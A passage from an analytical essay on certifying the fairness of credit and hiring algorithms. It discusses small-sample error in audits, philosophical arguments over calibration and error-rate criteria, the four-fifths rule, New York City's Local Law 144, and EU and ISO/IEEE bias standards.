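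The German Credit experiment was about this small. The dataset has 1,000 records, and the 2022 paper set aside 15% of them, about 150 people, for testing. Around 45 of those people would have been bad risks, perhaps 16 of them women. If the FPR was near 0.50, its gap between men and women had a standard error of about 0.16. The FPR gaps of 0.133 before rebalancing and 0.167 after it are therefore indistinguishable from each other and from zero. The test was far too small to support either failing the original model or passing the rebalanced one.

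By contrast, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans. Even a large dataset can have too few people in some groups once an auditor divides it. The Adult census data have 48,842 records, but some combinations of race and sex contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

### Correcting the bias

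Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects all six summary measures they examined, including the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups and the variance across groups. An attribute with 40 small groups will tend to look more unfair than one with 15 larger groups, even if the system treats everyone alike.

To correct the measured variance, the auditor estimates the sampling variance of each group's rate and subtracts the average of these estimates. Lum and colleagues did not study the Bias Index, but the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose an auditor with 30 repayers and 30 defaulters per group measures an index of 0.15, which is 0.0225 when squared. Subtracting 0.35 / 30, or 0.0117, leaves 0.0108, so the corrected index is about 0.10. This correction would remove many of the failures in the table's first row, but the corrected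 index would still be very uncertain.

Nishpaksh computes its 95% intervals by resampling the test data (bootstrapping). This is a sound way to show the uncertainty in a single gap between two reasonably large groups. An auditor who saw an FPR gap of 0.04 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.17 would know not to trust the gap. However, Prakash and colleagues print no intervals in their table of results.

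Bootstrapping the index adds a second round of sampling error to the first, so if a lender's true index is 0 and the measured one is 0.108, the resampled ones will typically be about 0.15. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance across groups contained the true value, zero, in none of 1,000 runs. Intervals corrected only for the original sampling error never contained it either. "Double-corrected" intervals, which also subtract the error that resampling adds, contained it in 99.7% of runs. On the census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and age, but the double-corrected ones included zero.

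Resampling also fails when a group is tiny. If the test includes five defaulters from a group and the lender approved none, every resample will have an FPR of 0 and the interval will have zero width. A lender with a true FPR of 0.30 would produce that result about one time in six. The intervals also do not reflect errors in inferring who belongs to the group.

### What a pass rule has to say

A rule that compares the measured value with a limit, as the 2022 procedure does, fails some fair systems and passes some unfair ones. How often it makes each error depends on the size of the test. Changing the rule to fail a system only if its gap is statistically significant would make small tests easier to pass. With 30 defaulters in each group and true FPRs of 0.20 and 0.40, the gap would not be significant in about three tests out of five, and the developer would pass because it had too little data.

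The opposite rule passes a system only if the whole confidence interval is within the limit. It suits a certificate better, because the buyer wants assurance that the gap is small, and it gives developers a reason to collect more data. But it requires large samples. To give a lender with equal FPRs of 0.30 an 80% chance of passing on that metric, the auditor needs about 440 defaulters from each group. If Adivasi women make up 4% of defaulters, a random sample would need about 11,000 defaulters to include enough of them.

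Many small developers could never meet that requirement for every group, so the rule needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for groups with too few people to judge. The rule should also set the minimum number of people with each outcome, specify how the auditor calculates the interval, and require a range rather than a single figure wherever the auditor inferred group membership. A certificate might then state that a lender passed for men and women and for Scheduled Castes, but that there were too few Scheduled Tribe women to judge.

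## Is one fairness criterion the right one to certify?

Even with accurate outcome data, known group membership and large samples, an auditor has to pick a fairness criterion. If fairness required only one criterion, the impossibility theorems would hardly matter for certification, since a system would pass or fail on that criterion alone. Philosophers have looked for such a criterion mainly by inventing small cases in which the fair procedure seems obvious, then checking which criteria that procedure meets.

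### Coins and rooms

The best-known case is in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person in a population gets a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.50.

This predictor seems clearly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to do better. It still makes mistakes, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands tails a quarter of the time.

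Hedden puts 20 people in each of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.60 and 10 have coins labelled 0.40. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share predicted heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
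| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists from the literature, including statistical parity, equalized odds and PPV equality. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because each score is the coin's actual chance of landing heads. The predictor would also fail an audit under the 2022 Fairness Score procedure, with a score of 0.85 using all five metrics or 0.81 using the three prediction metrics.

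The same rule makes more mistakes in room B because every coin there is close to even, while most coins in room A are easy to predict. Unequal base rates can't be the cause of this difference. A group's false positive rate is an average over its clear and unclear cases, so it depends on how many of each the group contains as well as on how the system treats them. Hedden credits this point, known as infra-marginality, to Ian Ayres and to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel.

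One counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness, but violating it may still be evidence that something is wrong.

Critics doubt that rooms can stand in for races or castes. Hedden accepts that room membership has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't affect anyone's coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a rival view, from Lazar and Stone, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably burdening others. People in room B have no such complaint, because nobody could know more about their coins than what is on the labels. Loan applicants often do, because the lender could have collected better data about them. Another reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that Hedden's case does not apply to most automated decision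 systems in use today, and that the criteria he rejects might be necessary for some of them.

Hedden's case also concerns predictions, while an audit usually covers decisions that help or hurt people. Hedden replies that a fair prediction can be used in an unfair policy, and that the best fix may be to change something other than the algorithm. If congestion charges hurt poor drivers, a government can keep the charges and cut poor people's taxes. This is reasonable advice for a government, but a company that sells a scoring tool can't change tax policy.

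### Does a higher false-positive rate mean a higher risk?

Long reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of the person who suffers the error. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone with an 8. A black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. This has the same effect as openly setting a lower threshold for black defendants, so Long considers calibration necessary when errors harm everyone equally.

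Long thinks unequal false positive rates are different, and illustrates this with a teacher who marks papers from two classes. Class 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while class 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are deserved.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
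| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B (FPR) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, in class 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as someone who wrote an A paper in class 1. Long replies that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either class, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in class 1 and therefore no complaint on behalf of his own class.

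The reply doesn't answer Filbert's question, because 20% is the chance that a given B is undeserved, and he is asking how often A papers get Bs. Whether he has a complaint also depends on how the teacher marks. If the teacher marks without knowing which class a paper comes from, Filbert's paper would have been treated the same in either class. The higher rate in class 2 would then mean that its A papers were closer to the borderline, and Long would be right. But if the teacher marks class 2 more harshly, Filbert has reason to wish he were in class 1.

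The same classroom example also gives a counterexample to equal PPV. Suppose a teacher misjudges one A paper in ten and one B paper in ten in both classes. In class 1 the teacher gives 11 Bs, of which 9 are deserved (82%). In class 2 the teacher gives 19, of which 18 are deserved (95%). The teacher treats every paper the same way and has equal error rates in both classes, but a B is more reliable in class 2.

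To make a B equally reliable in both classes, this teacher would have to take the class into account. Hedden accepts a similar consequence. If the coins had no labels, and everyone in room A had a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads while everyone in room B had one with a 0.3 chance, the scores could be calibrated only by basing them on the room. Hedden is inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration. For a lender, this could mean scoring applicants partly by sex or caste, which many people would say a fairness audit should catch.

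Long suggests two reasons why equal false positive rates seem attractive. The first is that people confuse them with a fair lottery. If the organizers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to go but have to leave out 30, each of the 150 should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. But a judge or lender does not know who is deserving, and can equalize deserving people's chances only by treating people with the same risk differently.

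The second reason is that calibration and equal FPRs can both sound like a demand for equal rates of wrongly labelled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, mistakenly defines the FPR as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is one minus the PPV.

### What calibration misses

A lender can satisfy calibration while ignoring useful information about one group. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in group B would repay, and records of past rent payments would split the 1,000 applicants into 200 with an 80% chance of repaying and 800 with a 17.5% chance. If a lender ignores these records and gives everyone in group B a score of 0.30, its scores for the group are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.70, it refuses all 1,000, including 160 repayers it would have approved if it had used the records. An auditor who certified calibration alone would pass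 this lender, even if the lender had ignored the records on purpose. Long agrees that calibration is not sufficient for fairness.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that calibration isn't always necessary for fairness either. They use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of wrongful discrimination. Under this definition, an act that doesn't involve hostility or contempt is wrongful discrimination only if acts of its kind leave members of a socially important group worse off than others.

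In the first example, Ann and Bob choose films using scores that are meant to give the chance that they will enjoy each one. An enjoyable film is worth +1, a bad one −1, and staying away 0, so each should watch a film if the chance of enjoying it is above 0.50. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If men enjoy only 40% of the films with a score of 0.60, Bob watches them and loses 0.2 per film on average. Men end up worse off, so the lack of calibration is unfair. Equal error rates would not protect them, since men might mistakenly watch films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while women mistakenly watched films they had a 40% chance of enjoying. Men would then lose an average of 0.8 per mistake and women 0.2.

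A second example is a judge who decides on parole, where the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If the judge keeps the same share of harmless men and harmless women in prison, the average harm is equal for these two groups, although a "high risk" rating must then be less reliable for one sex. Neither sex is worse off, so there is no discrimination under this definition.

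The second example depends on averaging harm over only the prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose 50% of the men and 70% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 30% of these prisoners in each group in prison. The average harm over all prisoners is then 0.15 for men and 0.21 for women. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this in a footnote and show that equalizing harm over all prisoners would require another criterion, which is also not calibration. The underlying risk scores in the example remain calibrated, so it counts against equal reliability of the final rating more than against calibration of the scores. Even so, the two examples give good reason to think that the right criterion depends on who uses a score and how its errors harm them.

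*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches the same result with a shorter argument. It argues that people do not usually consider a lack of calibration unfair in ordinary hiring, and that there is no obvious reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

Calibration is usually defended as making a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, people with a score of 8 fall into eight equal groups by race, age and sex, and the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. Calibration by race does not determine which of these rates is Emily's risk.

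Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group. A defender could reply that a certificate of calibration by race describes averages and guarantees nothing about Emily. Hu accepts that reading but thinks it leaves the certificate with much less moral force. Hu finds the same problem in other group criteria, so it is not a reason to prefer them to calibration.

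### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and error rates bear on different questions. Equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages.

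A test that is less accurate for one group is not necessarily unfair to that group either. In another of Hellman's examples, an exam reflects women's knowledge better than men's. Whether that is unfair to men depends partly on whether their grades are too low, too high or off in both directions.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. On ProPublica's figures, COMPAS's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its false-negative rate for black defendants, but half its false-negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that wrongly flagging a black defendant matters less than wrongly flagging a white one. Hellman finds such a difference suspicious because the data may be biased or the tool may compound an earlier injustice. The difference does not prove unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

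An auditor could sensibly use the ratio to decide where to look more closely, but as a pass mark it would fail systems that have treated everyone alike. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, a lender used calibrated scores and one threshold for everyone, so it weighed errors identically in both groups, yet the ratio was 0.95 in group A and 0.18 in group B. In Hedden's rooms example, the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, even though the base rates are equal.

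Others focus on people who are wrongly refused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant argues that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble proving it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of errors as initial evidence of unequal care.

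An applicant in group B who would have repaid but was refused has a real complaint, even if the scores are calibrated. But her complaint is at least as good a reason to collect better evidence as it is to equalize error rates. Rent records would help her prove that she is a good risk, whereas a lower threshold for group B would also approve many people who will default.

### Harm as a single number

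Another approach is to give up on a general criterion and judge each policy by its costs and benefits. In the abstract for a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions. Goel argues that it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat similarly risky people similarly.

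The decision rule follows from the costs. Let R be the cost of refusing someone who would repay and D the cost of a loan that defaults. For an applicant with a probability p of repaying, refusal has an expected cost of p × R and approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Approval is the less harmful choice when

p > D / (D + R)

Long derives a general version of this rule, and Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar use an equivalent one. With the usual $300 profit and $700 loss, the rule gives the lender's break-even threshold of 0.70.

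Now suppose the lender has calibrated scores that take only four values:

| Score | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 650 |

The base rates are again 0.50 and 0.30. The next table compares four policies under three sets of costs. The first set counts only the lender's costs, $300 for refusing a repayer and $700 for a default. The second adds costs to applicants, $700 for a refused repayer who has to borrow on worse terms elsewhere and $300 for a borrower who defaults, so each error costs $1,000 in total. The third raises the total cost of refusing a repayer to $2,000. Harm is in thousands of dollars.

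| Scores approved | Repayers refused | Defaults | Harm, lender's costs | Harm, equal costs | Harm, refusal costs double | Three-metric Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 only | 600 | 50 | **215** | 650 | 1,250 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 and above | 390 | 190 | 250 | **580** | 970 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 and above | 170 | 520 | 415 | 690 | **860** | 0.61 |
| 0.60 and above in A, 0.40 and above in B | 290 | 340 | 325 | 630 | 920 | 0.91 |

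Each set of costs has a different best policy, shown in bold. Once someone has chosen the costs, the total harm is easy to interpret. A total of $580,000 is an average of $290 per applicant, and a system that lowers that average to $280 does $10 less harm per applicant. A rise in the Fairness Score from 0.90 to 0.91 has no such interpretation.

When refusing a repayer costs the same in both groups, the only policy that passes on the Fairness Score is never the least harmful one. That could change if refusal cost more in group B, perhaps because its members have fewer other places to borrow. If refusing a repayer cost $2,000 in group B and $1,000 in group A, the passing policy, which uses separate thresholds, would do $760,000 of harm, compared with $810,000 for the best single threshold. This fits Long's view that groups may deserve different thresholds when errors cost them different amounts,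 but not merely because their base rates differ.

An auditor can also use a harm score to detect that the lender ignored the rent records. If only the lender's own costs are counted, refusing everyone in group B does $90,000 of harm, and using the records reduces that to $70,000. To see the difference, the auditor needs access to the records and has to compare the lender's model with a better one.

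Still, total harm does not measure fairness between groups. With equal costs and a threshold of 0.60, the harm per applicant is lower in group B ($260) than in group A ($320), even though the lender refuses 77% of the repayers in group B and 32% of those in group A. Group B's harm is lower partly because it has fewer repayers to refuse. An auditor would have to report both harm and error rates by group to show this.

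Some harms are also hard to price. Long notes that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights, and that philosophers disagree about how to weigh the risk of violating rights against the risk of harm. A dollar figure is at least plausible for a lost loan, but for a month in jail it would hide most of that disagreement.

### Who should choose the weights?

The people who decide how much harm each error does can agree on a range instead of exact figures. In the lending example, approving scores of 0.60 and above is the least harmful policy whenever refusing a repayer does between two thirds and one and a half times as much harm as a default.

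The lender knows its own costs best, but it has little reason to consider anyone else's. Using only its costs leads to the first policy, which refuses 600 of the 800 people who would repay. Applicants know how a refusal affects them, and without their evidence the second and third sets of costs would be guesses. But applicants have different interests, because a low threshold helps those who would repay and may leave others with debts they can't manage.

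A vendor is badly placed to choose a fairness criterion, because the consequences of errors can differ greatly among buyers of the same tool. Hedden gives the example of a private company that sells predictions to police departments and can only recommend how to use them. Such a company can reasonably vouch for the accuracy and calibration of its scores, but not for decisions it does not make.

The standard of proof in court is a useful precedent. Hellman explains that it reflects society's judgment about how bad it is to convict the innocent compared with freeing the guilty. Jurors apply that judgment to the evidence rather than making a new one for each defendant. A financial regulator could do the same for lending by hearing from lenders and borrowers, then publishing a range of weights for each type of error. Auditors would measure the harm. The range would have to differ by sector, since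 a refused loan and a missed cancer diagnosis do very different kinds of harm.

The regulator would also have to decide which people's harms to count. Long asks whether a court may consider harm to people other than the defendant and, if so, whether it could be more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people would miss them.

The choice of groups raises the same problem. Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's example of an algorithm that overrates the risk of older drivers with good credit and underrates the risk of those with bad credit. Eva considers the algorithm fair to older drivers because the errors cancel out, and he thinks society should first decide which groups are significant. Hu replies that this is little consolation to the older driver with good credit.

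An assessor who picks the metrics and limits under the TEC standard may be well qualified to measure error rates, but has no special authority to decide how many defaults are as bad as one wrongful refusal. The assessor also does not bear the consequences of either.

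## What do other standards and audit laws report instead of one score?

Neither US nor EU law combines fairness criteria into one number. American employment law tests for one kind of disparity and then lets the employer justify it. New York City makes employers publish ratios and leaves the public to judge them. The EU requires companies to look for bias but leaves the details to standards bodies, which have so far described methods without setting limits.

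### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies adopted common guidelines on the tests, interviews and other procedures employers use to select staff. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, the 80% test of selection rates that the EEOC (2024) uses to look for adverse impact.

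The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines works through an example:

| Group | Share hired | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 |

Only the American Indian ratio falls below 0.80. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for spotting serious discrepancies, not a legal definition, and gives examples where it misleads in each direction. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to show anything. If a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.80. The EEOC would still find adverse impact, because the ban is two and a half times as likely to exclude a Hispanic applicant and the national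 figures are large enough to rule out chance.

A low ratio does not decide a disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal job discrimination law. The worker in such a case claims that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, and must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

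This sequence lets the law use two conflicting criteria without averaging them. Comparing selection rates tests statistical parity, while the employer's defence depends on whether the procedure predicts job performance. The perfect predictor of repayment approved 30% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.60. An equally accurate hiring test with the same selection rates would fail the four-fifths rule, but its accuracy would give the employer a strong defence.

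The guidelines have a weakness similar to averaging. If an employer's whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine its parts, so an interview that favours black candidates can offset a written test that screens them out. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good overall result was no defence for a test with a disparate impact, because the law protects each applicant the test excludes. The EEOC also doesn't require employers to compare combined groups such as black women, because it reasons that a procedure that passes for race and sex separately is unlikely to harm them. The earlier example of Scheduled Caste women shows how this reasoning can fail.

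### From rule of thumb to software setting

A 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula and called it "disparate impact". Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that this gives the name of a whole body of law to one of its rough checks. American courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to this rule. They also consider which population is the right comparison and whether the employer had a good reason for the practice. Failing the four-fifths rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

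The formula also compares each group with the majority, whereas the original rule compares it with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose most applicants are white, and an employer hires 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants. The black rate passes under the formula because it is 84% of the white rate, but fails under the original rule because it is 70% of the Asian rate.

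Watkins and colleagues found an 80% threshold in six of seven fairness software packages in February 2022. Audit-AI described it as a legal requirement, and Aequitas applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, such as the false positive rate, a use the 1978 guidelines do not support. The open-source packages had been downloaded at least 600,000 times. Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold, accounted for more than half of those downloads, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold there, did not find one, and took the 80% from a competing package.

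### Federal policy in late 2026

The US government has largely abandoned disparate impact. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory wherever possible, and the EEOC ended its disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Education Department withdrew its own rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

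In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to hire by race. On this reading, employers can be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. Aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed job related, and most AI screening tools would probably meet such a low standard too.

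The opinion does not have the force of law, and workers can still sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so withdrawing the guidelines would not abolish it. The EEOC planned to finish withdrawing its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Other agencies could still apply them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the old approach, arguing that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

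Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

American employers face a serious legal risk if they use a different decision threshold for each group, whatever happens to the guidelines. Since 1991 Title VII has barred them from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An AI tool that scores applicants probably counts as such a test. An employer therefore could not copy the simulated lender that nearly equalized error rates with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30. A certificate that required equal error rates might lead employers to break the law.

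Discarding a test because of its results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a race-neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is hard to reconcile with the last step of a disparate-impact claim, under which an employer is liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less impact.

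### New York City publishes the ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool.

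The city's rules include a model summary for auditors to follow. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

The model's tables leave out another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, according to a note below them. If all 250 were women and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for women would be 0.81. The Native American ratio comes from only 41 applicants, and a 95% interval around it would run from about 0.60 to 1.21. The rules do not require intervals, but they let an auditor leave out a group with less than 2% of the people in the data.

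The figures may not describe the employer's own applicants. The rules require historical data from real use of the tool, but an employer can sometimes rely on other employers' data. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must explain why and say where the data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor tests the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. A ratio of 0.90 may therefore measure different things at two companies.

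For tools that produce a score, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it interviews no women. A paper also called *Local Law 144* (2023) found that this metric can underestimate bias, both in constructed examples and in real recruitment data. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which had the same problem.

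The published ratios also don't show who would have done the job well, so an auditor cannot calculate TPR, FPR or PPV from them, and the impossibility theorems don't apply. This makes the law easy to follow, but a tool that picked candidates at random would get excellent ratios.

### Few employers published anything

Groves and colleagues counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers from a job applicant's point of view. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires.

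The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that has one but doesn't disclose it. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since it could help a rejected applicant sue.

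The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. In the audit, published in December 2025, the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

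Complaints were an unpromising basis for enforcement from the start because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, as the Comptroller's press release points out (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has accepted most of the audit's recommendations.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits done under the law and reported problems with the data, the groups covered and the ratios. They sell auditing software, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but academic critics make the same complaints.

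### Who decides how much bias Europe accepts?

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training and test data for possible bias and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups.

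As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until the supporting standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The standards matter because a company that follows an officially recognized one can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write them. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that their draft on bias, prEN 18283, was still being written in July 2025. The "pr" marks a European standard that the bodies have not yet adopted.

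StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* summarizes the draft's scope as concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that is unwanted "according to their specification of the AI system". "Their" refers to the system's developer and the organization using it. If the final standard relies heavily on that phrase, they will have a large say in which biases count.

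Davis and Schmidt accept that standards bodies have technical expertise, can update their documents faster than a legislature, and give companies legal certainty. But the question of how much bias is acceptable is largely moral and political, and these bodies have no obvious right to answer it. They could instead seek agreement among the interested parties, who may never agree. A standard precise enough to help developers also could not fit every use of AI.

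Standards bodies are suited to specifying how to calculate a rate, how many people a test needs and how to report uncertainty. They can do this without deciding how large a gap is too large. New York's rules, for example, specify a formula and a list of groups but set no limit on the gap. Legislators or sector regulators could set the limits and the weights for different errors.

### What the ISO and IEEE standards contain

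International standards bodies have mostly stayed on the technical side of that line.

| Standard | Type | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Catalogue | Sources of bias and ways to measure it, including equalized odds and statistical parity |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Process and techniques | Ways to treat unwanted bias over the life of a system that classifies or predicts |
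| IEEE 7003-2024 | Process | Identifying who the system affects, checking that the data represent them, and keeping a "bias profile" of the decisions made |
| IEEE 3198-2025 | Catalogue and test method | Causes of unfairness, definitions of fairness, metrics for each and test procedures |

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body that also writes standards. Judging by their published scopes, none of the four sets a value that a system must reach. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it.

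CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791 as a European technical specification. Davis and Schmidt note that it is not yet a standard, and that it does not address the hard question of what bias is and how far to reduce it. A company could follow all four documents, record every choice, and still sell a system with a large gap in error rates, though following them would make it easier for someone else to find out why the gap exists.

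### Comparing the alternatives to an average

A certificate can do several things with the metrics besides averaging them, and the lender's classifiers show how much the choice matters. Classifier P equalizes PPV and TPR across the two groups, classifier E equalizes TPR and FPR, and classifier C is a compromise between P and E.

| Rule for passing | Perfect predictor | P | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
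| Gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV all within 0.10 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lowest approval rate at least 80% of the highest | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| TPR and PPV at least 0.60 and FPR at most 0.30 in every group | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gaps in TPR and FPR within 0.05, nothing else | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gap in PPV within 0.05, nothing else | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The simplest alternative is to have no rule for passing and print the rates. For classifier E, tested on all 2,000 applicants with known outcomes, the certificate could show these figures with their 95% intervals:

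| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) | 0.42 (0.39–0.45) |
| TPR | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) |
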